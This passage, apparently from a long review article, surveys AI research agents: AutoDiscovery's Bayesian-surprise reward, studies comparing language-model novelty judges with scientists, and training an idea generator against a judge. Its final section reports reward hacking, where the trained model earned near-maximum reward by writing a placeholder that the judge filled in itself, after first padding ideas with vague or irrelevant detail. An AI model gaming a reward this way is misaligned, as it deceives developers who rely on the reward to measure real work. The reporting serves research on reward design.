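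The rewards guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each tested hypothesis is a node in a tree. To extend a node, the model reads the findings on the branch that leads to it and proposes a follow-up. The agent chooses which node to extend by comparing scores:

score = surprises / visits + C · √(2 log(visits to parent) / visits)

The counts of surprises and visits include those further down the same branch. The first term favours branches that have often led to surprises, and the second favours branches the agent has rarely visited. The designer sets C, which determines how strongly the agent prefers rarely visited branches.

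### Surprising to people, but no more useful

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, allowing 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than the other search methods, which included proposing every hypothesis independently and always extending the branch with the best record. It did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. With o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, AutoDiscovery no longer beat the method of always extending the best branch.

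These results show that the search is good at finding hypotheses that score well on its own reward. The previous section's comparison of four rewards on four datasets also tested whether people were surprised. For three of the rewards, Agarwal and colleagues simply asked the model whether each hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with a master's or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject then assessed each of 1,620 hypotheses. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1.

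| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to people | Useful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interestingness | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.78 |

About two thirds of the hypotheses AutoDiscovery flagged as surprising also surprised people. Asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising worked worst, so comparing its beliefs before and after a test seems essential. But raters found the more surprising hypotheses no more useful or interesting. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that usefulness, like interestingness, is too vague to measure. It could also mean that surprise does little to make a hypothesis useful.

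The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they needed only a degree in a subject such as engineering or statistics, not experience in the dataset's field. They typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The survey asked how likely each hypothesis was to be true and didn't ask about surprise directly, so a "surprise" was presumably a result that conflicted with the rater's guess. Someone guessing after a minute's thought may be much easier to surprise than a specialist, although raters who said they knew the field well gave a similar figure for surprise, 0.62.

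### Paying twice for the same finding

On the alarm machine, an agent rewarded for information gain could expect to earn no more bits in total than it lacked at the start, because it carried its beliefs from one step to the next. AutoDiscovery had no such limit, because it measured the starting belief for each hypothesis without showing the model any earlier findings. As Amayuelas and colleagues note, AutoDiscovery's results stay in the search tree and never update the model.

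In June 2026, several of AutoDiscovery's developers reported the consequences in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson et al., 2026). They count a surprise when the model's mean belief in a hypothesis moves by at least 0.3. Suppose the agent uses school records to test the hypothesis that pupils in larger classes read better. If the data support the hypothesis and the mean belief rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the change of 0.65 counts as a surprise.

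The agent then tests the same hypothesis for rural schools alone. The model's belief starts at 0.25 again, because the prompt doesn't mention the first result, and ends at 0.9 again, so the agent earns a second reward. If the prompt had included the first result, the belief might have started at 0.8, and a change of 0.1 would not have earned a reward. If the belief keeps starting at 0.25, the agent could collect more rewards for urban schools, for girls and for pupils born in March. The reward fails in much the same way as it did for the agent that tested an alloy at 601 °C and then at 602 °C.

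To measure the problem, Agarwal and colleagues reanalyzed AutoDiscovery runs of 200 hypotheses each, three on each of five datasets. This time, they put the 25 most similar earlier findings in the prompt before asking for the starting belief. The average number of surprises per run fell from 85.1 to 53.3, so about 37% of the original surprises had been spurious.

That percentage is a net figure. The earlier findings eliminated 53.5% of the original surprises, but they also led the model to expect some wrong results, which created new surprises equal to 16% of the original number. Some of these new surprises may be especially valuable. For example, if larger classes go with better reading everywhere except in rural schools, an agent that remembers its earlier findings has more reason to be surprised by the exception.

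More memory wasn't always better. When the prompt contained every earlier finding instead of the 25 most similar, the number of surprises fell by only 28.2.

Experts in neuroscience and social science also assessed 50 hypotheses in each field, and were shown the five most similar earlier findings for each hypothesis. AutoDiscovery had counted 44 of the neuroscience hypotheses and 32 of the social science ones as surprising. The experts judged that earlier findings substantially implied 13 of the 44 (29.54%) and 8 of the 32 (25%). The samples are small, and the paper is inconsistent about what the experts agreed to. In one place it describes the hypotheses as derivable from earlier findings, and in another it says only that those findings would have been informative.

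### Why correcting the reward changed nothing

The obvious fix is to calculate the reward from the updated beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues tried this, and the new reward measured discovery better. The agent explored different hypotheses but found almost exactly the same number of genuine surprises, meaning those that still counted after the update.

The likely reason is that the reward affected only part of the agent's decision. It helped determine which branch to extend, but the agent then picked at random from the follow-ups that the model had proposed for that branch. The model proposed these follow-ups after reading the branch's findings, so many were probably close variants of those findings. A low reward could show that a variant was redundant only after the agent had tested it. It could also send the agent to another branch, but the model would probably propose close variants there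 too.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how the agent chooses candidates. The agent first measures the model's belief in each candidate with and without the earlier findings, and discards the candidate if the two beliefs differ by more than 0.2. It would discard the rural schools hypothesis without testing it, because the beliefs are 0.25 and 0.8. It then picks the remaining candidate whose text is least similar, on average, to the nearest earlier hypotheses. This is essentially novelty search, with similarity between texts in place of distance in a maze. The agent also removes rewordings of hypotheses it has already tested, which AutoDiscovery previously did only at the end of a run.

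Each step catches cases that the others miss. If the agent has tested an obvious hypothesis and the result didn't surprise the model, a rewording of that hypothesis passes the belief filter because the model's belief hasn't changed. The opposite of an unusual finding can look diverse because its text is far from most earlier hypotheses, even though the finding has already settled it.

With 500 hypotheses per run, the full method produced 30.62% more genuine surprises than the original search, or about 41 more per run. Removing rewordings accounted for roughly half of this gain, since the original search with only that change produced about 21 fewer surprises than the full method. Once the new selection steps were in place, switching from the old reward to the corrected one made little difference.

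Part of the gain comes from how it was measured, since the same model and the same kind of memory were used both to filter the candidates and to determine which surprises were genuine. The hypotheses did become more varied, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report whether experts found the additional ones surprising.

The filter also relies on earlier findings being correct. If the first result about class sizes came from a programming error, it would still raise the model's belief about rural schools to 0.8. The agent would then discard the test that might have exposed the error. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve a second look.

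### New to the model, known to science

An agent that remembers its own findings can still be surprised by something other researchers published years ago. In the original paper, Agarwal and colleagues expected this gap to close quickly as models improved, especially models that can look up the literature. They also suggested including information such as citations when calculating surprise.

In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on data from 1,097 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied public collection. The first run tested 100 hypotheses and strengthened the model's belief in 27, none of them clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short comments on these findings. The second run, which used the comments, tested 500 hypotheses and strengthened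 the model's belief in 108, including 13 where the belief rose by more than 0.2.

One of the 13 concerned invasive lobular carcinoma, the second most common type of breast cancer. AutoDiscovery found that two genes that help restrain immune cells, PDCD1 and CD274, were more active in lobular tumours than in the more common ductal ones. The result matters because several trials of immunotherapy have excluded lobular cancer. It also counted as surprising, because the model's belief in it had started below 0.5.

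The finding should have been less surprising to scientists, because Du and colleagues' *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) had already reported more immune activity in lobular tumours, using data from the same collection. They had also checked the result in METABRIC, the second dataset that Majumder and colleagues used to confirm theirs. The earlier work covered only one subtype of the disease. Majumder and colleagues cite it and say their contribution is to extend the result to other subtypes and add laboratory tests. In the headline of *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*, GeekWire makes a stronger claim, that researchers "hadn't noticed" the finding for years.

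The confirmation is also modest. In METABRIC, the median activity of PDCD1 was 5.54 in lobular tumours and 5.48 in ductal ones, and the difference for CD274 was equally small. Both differences were statistically significant, with p-values just above 0.03. In the laboratory, the researchers found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in normal breast tissue. This test didn't include ductal tumours, so it couldn't show that the two cancers differ.

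### Errors that look like discoveries

A faulty analysis can surprise a model as much as a real discovery, because the model usually sees only the reported result. Agarwal and colleagues showed how strongly a prompt can affect a model's beliefs. GPT-4o's belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. It fell to 0.51 when the prompt included 25 statements for the hypothesis and 25 against it, as if the model had no prior knowledge of the subject. AutoDiscovery combines the answers from before and after the statements are added, which gave a more sensible 0.74, but a convincing error can still change the belief substantially.

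A reward for surprise also selects for errors. When the model's belief about a hypothesis is right, a correct analysis earns nothing, but a faulty one can earn a reward. Suppose that 2% of analyses give the wrong answer, and that any result contradicting the model's belief counts as a surprise. An agent tests 500 hypotheses, and its model is wrong about 50 of them. On average, those 50 produce 49 real surprises and the other 450 produce 9 false ones, so about 16% of the surprises are errors. If a better model is wrong about only 10 of the 500, there are on average 9.8 real surprises and 9.8 false ones, so half of the surprises are errors even though the analyses are just as reliable as before.

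The 2% comes from a check of 175 experiments on one dataset, in which Agarwal and colleagues judged that about 98% of the implementations had followed the plan. The judges had co-written the paper and worked from summaries of the plans and results. The rate of wrong answers is probably higher than 2%, because code can faithfully follow an unsound plan.

AutoDiscovery's instructions also encourage the model to look at subsets of the data and to combine columns into new variables. Both make it easier to find patterns that arose by chance. If an agent ran 500 independent tests for effects that didn't exist, about 25 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

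*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured a related problem with eleven language models. Each model analyzed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect. The model had ten rounds to improve its analysis and saw the estimate and p-value each time. Depending on the model, the final analysis found a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments instead of the expected 5%. The rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9% when the models had to commit to each version of the analysis before seeing the next batch of data.

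Asking another model to check the findings may not be enough. *CONFIRM* (2026), a paper on brain-scan research, reports that model judges accepted findings distorted by differences between scanning sites even when they were shown evidence of the distortion. Its proposed system fixes the claim and the analysis plan in advance and uses set rules to decide what to report. *Fisher-R1* (2026) found that agents can make subtle mistakes even when the hypothesis test is well defined.

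Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of AutoDiscovery's surprises are true. Majumder and colleagues followed up only one of their 13 and expect some of the surprising hypotheses to be wrong. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes another success. The economist Sanchaita Hazra was studying how academics edit AI-written abstracts, and AutoDiscovery found that people with doctorates edited them more than people with lower degrees. Hazra later confirmed the result independently and published it. But researchers chose both findings because they looked promising, so they are weak evidence about the thousands of others.

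Testing a random sample of surprises on data the agent had never seen would give a better estimate. Users could also hide part of each dataset from the agent and reward only surprises that appear in both parts. That would remove many chance patterns, though a flaw in data collection would affect both parts. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that a significant result on a single dataset doesn't verify a claim, and that agents should mainly look for ways their claims could fail.

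### Surprise and scientific impact

Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because of evidence that surprising research has more influence. Shi and Evans analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023). They built a model that predicted which keywords would appear together in the next year's papers, and which journals those papers would cite together. They counted a paper as surprising if the model had assigned a low probability to its combination of keywords or journals.

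Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and journals were among the 10% most cited of their year, about five times the rate for a random paper. Unusual combinations of journals mattered more than unusual combinations of keywords, and the effect was strongest when researchers from one field published in a distant one.

This is a different kind of surprise from the one AutoDiscovery rewards. One of the 15 most cited papers of all time describes a computer tool for searching databases of proteins and DNA. In Shi and Evans's data, its combination of journals was more surprising than those of 97% of papers, but its keywords were more surprising than those of only 15%. The paper introduced a useful tool without overturning anyone's belief about biology. AutoDiscovery would have little chance of connecting fields in this way, because it chooses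 questions only within the datasets people give it.

Shi and Evans also studied only published papers and patents. Referees had presumably rejected some of the surprising papers that were wrong, whereas AutoDiscovery rewards a surprise before anyone has reviewed it. The researchers whose work they studied weren't trying to raise Shi and Evans's score. An agent that searches for surprise directly will also find the errors and chance patterns that produce it, so the link between surprise and impact could be much weaker.

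## Language models as judges of new research ideas

AutoDiscovery measures novelty indirectly, by how far an experiment changes a model's belief. Many research agents instead ask a language model whether an idea is new before anyone tests it. The answer costs a few cents and can be used to choose which ideas to test. In 2026, several groups compared such answers with the judgments of scientists and peer reviewers, and the models did poorly in most of the comparisons. These errors arose in ordinary use, since none of the models was judging ideas from a generator trained to get favorable judgments from it. The next section covers generators trained that way.

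### A scoring rubric and its uses

*NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that turns a topic into a complete paper. The agent searches the literature, proposes several hypotheses, then searches again for each one to discard any that overlap with earlier work. To compare NanoResearch with four other agents, Xu and colleagues had a language model score the novelty of each agent's idea from 1 to 10. The judge sees the idea and a list of baselines (existing methods for the same task).

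| Score | What the idea adds to the baselines |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Almost nothing: only wording, settings or training details differ |
| 3–4 | A weak variation whose core method mostly overlaps |
| 5–6 | One clear local change, such as a new module or a new mix of known parts |
| 7–8 | A substantially different mechanism or structure |
| 9–10 | A distinct core idea that goes beyond routine recombination |

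The judge's prompt includes instructions to "focus on the core mechanism rather than surface complexity" and not to give too much credit for tuning a method or swapping one standard network for another. Along with the score, the judge has to name the closest baseline and give a reason. These precautions are sensible, but the judge compares the idea mainly with the listed baselines, so a method published last year could score a 9 if the list leaves it out.

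NanoResearch averaged 4.96 in its first round and 5.65 in its third, after storing lessons from the first two. The other agents scored between 2.95 and 4.56. Scores around 5 fit the tasks, which asked for incremental research.

In other agents, the verdict determines what happens to an idea. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 17 such systems. AI Scientist, which also writes whole papers, searches the literature and accepts or rejects each idea. CoI-Agent generates a replacement for each idea it rejects, and several systems rank their ideas against one another. A wrong verdict can leave a good idea untested or waste an experiment on something already known.

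### Comparing judges with scientists

The largest comparison comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each preprint's puzzle, background and hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed their own hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each participating author rated five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. The 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

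Three language-model judges rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions. Their scores never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure, so a judge's scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists scored weak ideas harshly. When Bao and colleagues encouraged the judges to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of their ratings rose by only 0.33 points.

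The judges also rated the authors' own hypotheses as less novel than the models'. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them averages of 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, however, so the study can't show whether they would have reversed this order.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, did ask experts to compare both kinds, using research questions, which are easier to judge than complete proposals. They reconstructed the authors' original questions from 746 computer science papers. Models then read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and wrote five questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two judges compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and chose the less obvious one. The experts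 didn't know which question came from the model.

| Evaluator | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

Part of this gap may come from giving the model five attempts. If a judge scored six equally good questions at random, one of the model's five would come first 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore weak evidence of a preference. Chance explains the first expert's choices less easily, because random scoring would put the authors' single question first only 17% of the time. The second expert's preference was much milder, and the two experts agreed in only 60% of cases.

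On the full set of questions, the judges' ratings changed with how the questions were presented, and this effect doesn't depend on the number of attempts. When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' question in 27.2% of cases. When they saw the same questions all together, the figure rose to 49.1%.

The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to a single background paper. When asked about this on the same 50 cases, the judges rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources 82% and 90% of the time. Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that a judge should score narrowness separately, and point out that these ratings matched the first expert's choices in 72% to 76% of cases. But that is only slightly better than the roughly two thirds expected by chance, since both the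 expert and the judges favoured the authors' question most of the time.

Changing the generator's prompt made its questions broader, and the judges then rated them as less original. Both experts still preferred the authors' questions (62% and 56%), so narrowness was probably not the only problem.

### The same ideas with a different prompt

The same model can also give conflicting judgments. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They took the novel ideas from highly rated papers whose reviewers had praised their originality. The less novel ideas came either from rejected papers whose reviewers had criticised their originality, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they simply asked for a new idea in a given area.

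In one test, the judge had to choose the more novel of two ideas. It compared each pair six times, three times in each order, and the majority verdict counted. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with a generated idea, leaving out the reviewers cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed 55.8% of its verdicts. The changed verdicts reveal errors even if the novelty labels are unreliable, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

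It was hard to predict which judge would be unstable. When people had written both ideas, the same change moved Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 points and GPT-5.4 by only about 7. A developer who tested the judges only on human papers would have thought GPT-5.4 was steadier and chosen it.

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested instructions like those in the NanoResearch rubric. Removing the warning against trivial contributions made all six judges worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones. But when the judges assessed ideas one at a time, with generated ideas still included, removing the warning improved three judges, hurt two, and left one about the same. A careful rubric may therefore help one model and harm another.

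The choice of judging prompt can affect published comparisons between agents. Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing only the prompt altered between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 percentage points. In its first round, NanoResearch led its closest rival by 0.4 points out of 10, but the ideas were judged with only one prompt, and another reasonable prompt might have reversed their order.

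### Old ideas that pass as new

Some generated ideas aren't new. In *All That Glitters is not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 research documents written by language models were plagiarized and to look for the sources, which reviewers don't normally do. The experts found that 24% of the documents either closely paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the researchers who wrote the original papers checked these findings. These documents didn't credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copying.

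Liu and colleagues tested whether the novelty checks in research agents would catch this kind of copying. They had a model disguise each of 95 machine-learning papers, all of which appeared after the judge's training data ended, as a new proposal in four ways. The disguises ranged from changing only the voice to starting from a different theory and reorganising the whole argument. Each disguised copy was allowed to share at most 2% of its six-word sequences with the original.

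Each check then compared the copy with a list of up to 20 papers that included the original. Liu and colleagues repeated the test without the original in the list. They also tested 400 generated ideas that no paper in the list covered but that researchers later published, at least in part. A good check should reject the copies when the original is in the list and accept the 400 ideas.

The checks came from seven existing systems: AI Scientist, its second version, CoI-Agent, a filter by Si and colleagues, ResearchAgent's originality rating, ScholarEval, and AutoResearchClaw. ScholarEval scores a proposal's contributions against earlier papers. AutoResearchClaw compares words and doesn't use a language model. The last row is ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own method.

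| Check | Copies rejected, original in list | Copies rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 100% | 23.9% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 95.3% | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 96.8% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 100% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 88.9% | 68.4% | 98.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |
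| ClaimNov | 96.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |

Five of the existing checks caught most of the copies, but four of those five also rejected a large share of the ideas that researchers went on to publish. The filter by Si and colleagues rejected nearly everything. Liu and colleagues had to choose the pass marks for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second AI Scientist themselves, so the results for those three partly reflect their choices.

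ClaimNov breaks a proposal into its main claims, usually two or three, and compares each with similar claims in earlier papers. A second model reads these comparisons before deciding whether the proposal is new. ClaimNov's advantage over CoI-Agent is clearest for proposals that combine old and new parts. When Liu and colleagues inserted one existing contribution into each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov accepted 91 and CoI-Agent 76. On the main tests, their difference wasn't statistically clear. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the disguises, generated the later-published ideas and judged them, which could have made the judging unusually easy or hard.

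The middle column shows what could happen when an agent's literature search misses the original. Suppose an agent produces 100 ideas and 24 of them restate existing work, the share that Gupta and Pruthi found. If its search finds the original for half of those 24, a check with CoI-Agent's rates would accept about 11 of the restatements and about 73 of the 76 new ideas. About 13% of the accepted ideas would then be restatements.

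### Why the judges get novelty wrong

A judge might mistake unfamiliar wording for a new idea, hesitate to give a low score, prefer text that a model wrote, or not know the earlier work. The last of these is the best isolated, because Liu and colleagues left the proposal unchanged and removed only the original paper. For CoI-Agent, that cut the rejection rate from 96.8% to 8.2%. The judge could recognise the copy, but only when it had the source.

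Giving a judge more papers doesn't always solve the problem, though. In Schopf and Färber (2026), *Is this Idea Novel?*, seven models received an average of about 25 related titles and abstracts with each idea. The ideas came from 1,381 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, and reviewers' scores placed each idea in one of five novelty categories. Schopf and Färber measured accuracy in each category with the F1 score:

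F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For a given category, precision is the share of the ideas a model puts there that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's ideas that the model finds. All seven models scored 0 out of 100 for the lowest category, so none of them correctly identified any idea as not novel. Only 15 of the 277 ideas in the test set were in that category, but the models also did poorly overall. GPT-5 had the best average across the five categories, at 17.2.

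The models' explanations were much better than their scores. By an automated count, the explanations included 86% to 90% of the reviewers' points about what earlier work had already done. The models apparently identified the overlap but still put most ideas in the third or fourth category.

This looks like a reluctance to say no, and Bao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their judges. But five of Schopf and Färber's seven models also scored zero for the highest category, so they were avoiding both ends of the scale. Reluctance also can't explain the checks that rejected nearly every later-published idea. The checks that used a language model all used the same one, yet they rejected between 0% and 98.5% of those ideas, so how often a judge says no depends heavily on the question and the pass mark.

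Models may be more consistently unlikely to propose that an effect doesn't exist. Authors proposed this in only 0.8% of the papers Bao and colleagues studied, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did.

The evidence on wording is mixed. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that the authors' questions were slightly closer in wording to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were, although experts considered the authors' questions less obvious. Judges that associate distance from earlier texts with originality would tend to favor GPT-5.5's questions instead. Bao and colleagues tested several measures of unusual wording, including rare word sequences and distance between texts, and found that they were about as accurate as chance at predicting which of two ideas a scientist would call more novel. But the disguised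 papers show that rewording alone doesn't fool most language-model judges when they can see the original, though AutoResearchClaw's word comparison missed more than three quarters of the copies.

None of these comparisons isolates a preference for model-written text. In Bao and colleagues' study, the models' hypotheses differed from the authors' in content as well as authorship. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' study, the same Gemini model worded both kinds of question and later preferred GPT-5.5's. Sternlicht and colleagues found that judges were usually less accurate at comparing ideas when one of them was generated. When judging one idea at a time, however, none of the six judges did noticeably worse with generated ideas, and four did better. A cleaner test would have a model rewrite human ideas without changing their content, then compare the scores before and after.

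Searching the literature helped Sternlicht and colleagues' judges only a little, and sometimes hurt. In one case, a judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, then reversed that rating after reading a separate paper on each. A newer model with unlimited web searches scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 and cost ten times as much. Many of the generated ideas were probably routine combinations of known parts, so there may have been no single earlier paper to find.

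These results suggest that current judges can often recognise a restated paper when given the original, but struggle to grade how much an unpublished idea adds. An agent needs both abilities, and a good result on a test of one is weak evidence of the other.

### Where judges do well

Some judges did well in Sternlicht and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4.6 judged ideas one at a time from a mixture of novel human papers and generated ideas, and its F1 score, averaged over the categories "novel" and "not novel", was 88.9. When the less novel ideas came from people, it scored 80.5. The cheapest prompts beat two purpose-built novelty evaluators by 8 to 29 points, at as little as one thirty-second of the cost, so a simple judge can be a reasonable choice.

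The test was easier than the one a research agent faces. It compared some of the best papers at a leading conference with ideas that an older model had produced in one attempt. An agent usually has to choose among ideas of similar quality from the same source. Newer models weren't reliably better judges. GPT-5.1 outscored both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when judging single ideas.

The labels are also open to question, because Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the human ideas. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, without knowing which ideas were human. The professor chose the human idea every time. That supports the assumption, but it is one person's judgment of a small sample.

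Schopf and Färber's labels have a different weakness. They come from reviewers who scored novelty and significance together after reading the whole paper, including the results. The models saw only a summary of the problem, the aim and the method. Some of the models' errors may reflect missing information or a different idea of what the score should measure.

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do. In reviewers' ratings of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. The ratings Bao and colleagues collected themselves came from individual scientists with their own tastes, so even an excellent judge would have fallen well short of a correlation of 1.

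A weak judge can still be better than none. Suppose an agent picks the highest-scoring of ten ideas, and both the judge's scores and the scientists' ratings follow a bell curve. A perfect judge would, on average, pick an idea rated about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.35 with the scientists' ratings would pick one about 0.5 standard deviations above it, compared with zero for a random choice. The estimate for the weaker judge no longer holds if something is searching for ideas that the judge overrates.

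### Training a judge on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model, a model that learns to score outputs from people's preferences. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, and turned each scientist's ratings into pairs in which one hypothesis had scored higher. The model learned scores r for which the following probability matched those preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

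The probability is 0.5 if two hypotheses have the same score, and about 0.73 if A's score is one point higher. Training also pushed the scores of two hypotheses further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more.

The table shows how often different methods agreed with scientists on pairs that the model hadn't seen. The first three rows cover all fields, and the last two cover biology, which supplied most of the data.

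| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| New reward model, trained on all fields | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| New reward model, trained on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

Bao and colleagues report that their models improve on the strongest baselines, which score each idea separately, by up to 27%, and by 14 percentage points on average. The judge that rated ideas separately did worse than chance on novelty, largely because it often gave both ideas almost the same score. A standard judge that compared the ideas directly came much closer to their models' performance and beat the general reward model on feasibility in biology. However, its preferences changed when Bao and colleagues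 asked the question in a different but logically equivalent way.

The biology model's 69% is also higher than the 61% agreement between reviewers, but the two tasks differ. The reviewers rated complete papers and were trying to assess quality, not to predict someone else's opinion. Bao and colleagues warn that their model captures current scientific taste and will need new ratings as fields change.

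A model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible idea 41% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. An agent that selects purely for novelty could therefore choose ideas that are somewhat harder to carry out.

### Novelty and the ideas scientists would pursue

Scientists gave novelty little weight when deciding whether they would pursue a hypothesis. Bao and colleagues estimated how scientists' willingness changed with each rating while the other ratings stayed the same. One extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. By these figures, a hypothesis two points more novel but one point less probable would be slightly less attractive, because it would gain 0.24 points of willingness and lose 0.31.

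Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, rating such hypotheses as more feasible and more probable but less novel. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, even when they rated them as highly as less-cited scientists did. All participants knew that a model had written the hypotheses, which may explain some of this reluctance.

This caution isn't necessarily a good guide to research value. A biologist who bears the consequences of a failed experiment has reason to prefer a safe hypothesis, but if everyone in a field does so, the field may miss important discoveries. Bao and colleagues recorded what scientists said they would do, not what they later did or whether it succeeded. A later section considers outcomes. Still, an agent that filters ideas by novelty selects for a quality that these scientists weighted less than half as heavily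 as probability. Probability was also the rating that the judges predicted best.

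## Training an idea generator against a judge

The judges in the last section made their mistakes on ideas that nobody had tailored to them. When a developer trains a generator on a judge's verdicts, every wrong approval teaches the generator to produce more outputs like the one approved. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to propose research ideas this way. At one point during development, the model was earning nearly the maximum reward for outputs that contained no idea.

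### The training loop

Salimi and colleagues collected accepted papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, and kept roughly the top half by review score. For each paper, a language model wrote a short question that stated the problem without hinting at the solution. In an example from their instructions, the paper introduces a graph neural network, and the question is how to predict the strength of a molecule's binding to a protein more efficiently.

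The model being trained, which sees only the question, proposes eight ideas. A judge compares each idea with the paper's abstract and gives a reward of 1 if the core method matches and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then compares each idea with the rest of its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the eight ideas

The update makes ideas with a positive advantage more likely and ideas with a negative one less likely. If the judge approves one idea out of eight, the average is 0.125, so the approved idea has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has one of −0.125. If the judge approves all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The full training set had 2,476 questions, so 15 passes through it at eight ideas per question would produce about 300,000 ideas.

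The judge checks whether an idea matches accepted work and never assesses its novelty. Salimi and colleagues chose to reward a match because they consider language models more reliable at detecting similarity than novelty. That fits the previous section's finding that judges often recognise a restated paper when they are given the original.

### The placeholder

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and read the resulting ideas. The model learned to write ideas that were very long, full of specific but irrelevant detail, or vague and generic. All of these probably make a false match more likely. A long idea mentions more methods, one of which may be right, and a vague idea doesn't contradict the abstract.

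Then the model began to write a placeholder, such as "... your answer here ...", where the idea should have been. The judge, which had the question and the abstract in its prompt, filled the gap with an idea it wrote in its own reasoning. It compared this idea with the abstract, found a good match, and gave the model a reward of 1. Like H59 in Eurisko, the model got credit for work it hadn't done.

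The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the data, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. A score that high should have looked suspicious, because to earn it honestly the model would have to guess the method of almost every paper from a question of about twenty words. Salimi and colleagues found the cause by reading outputs that had earned the reward.

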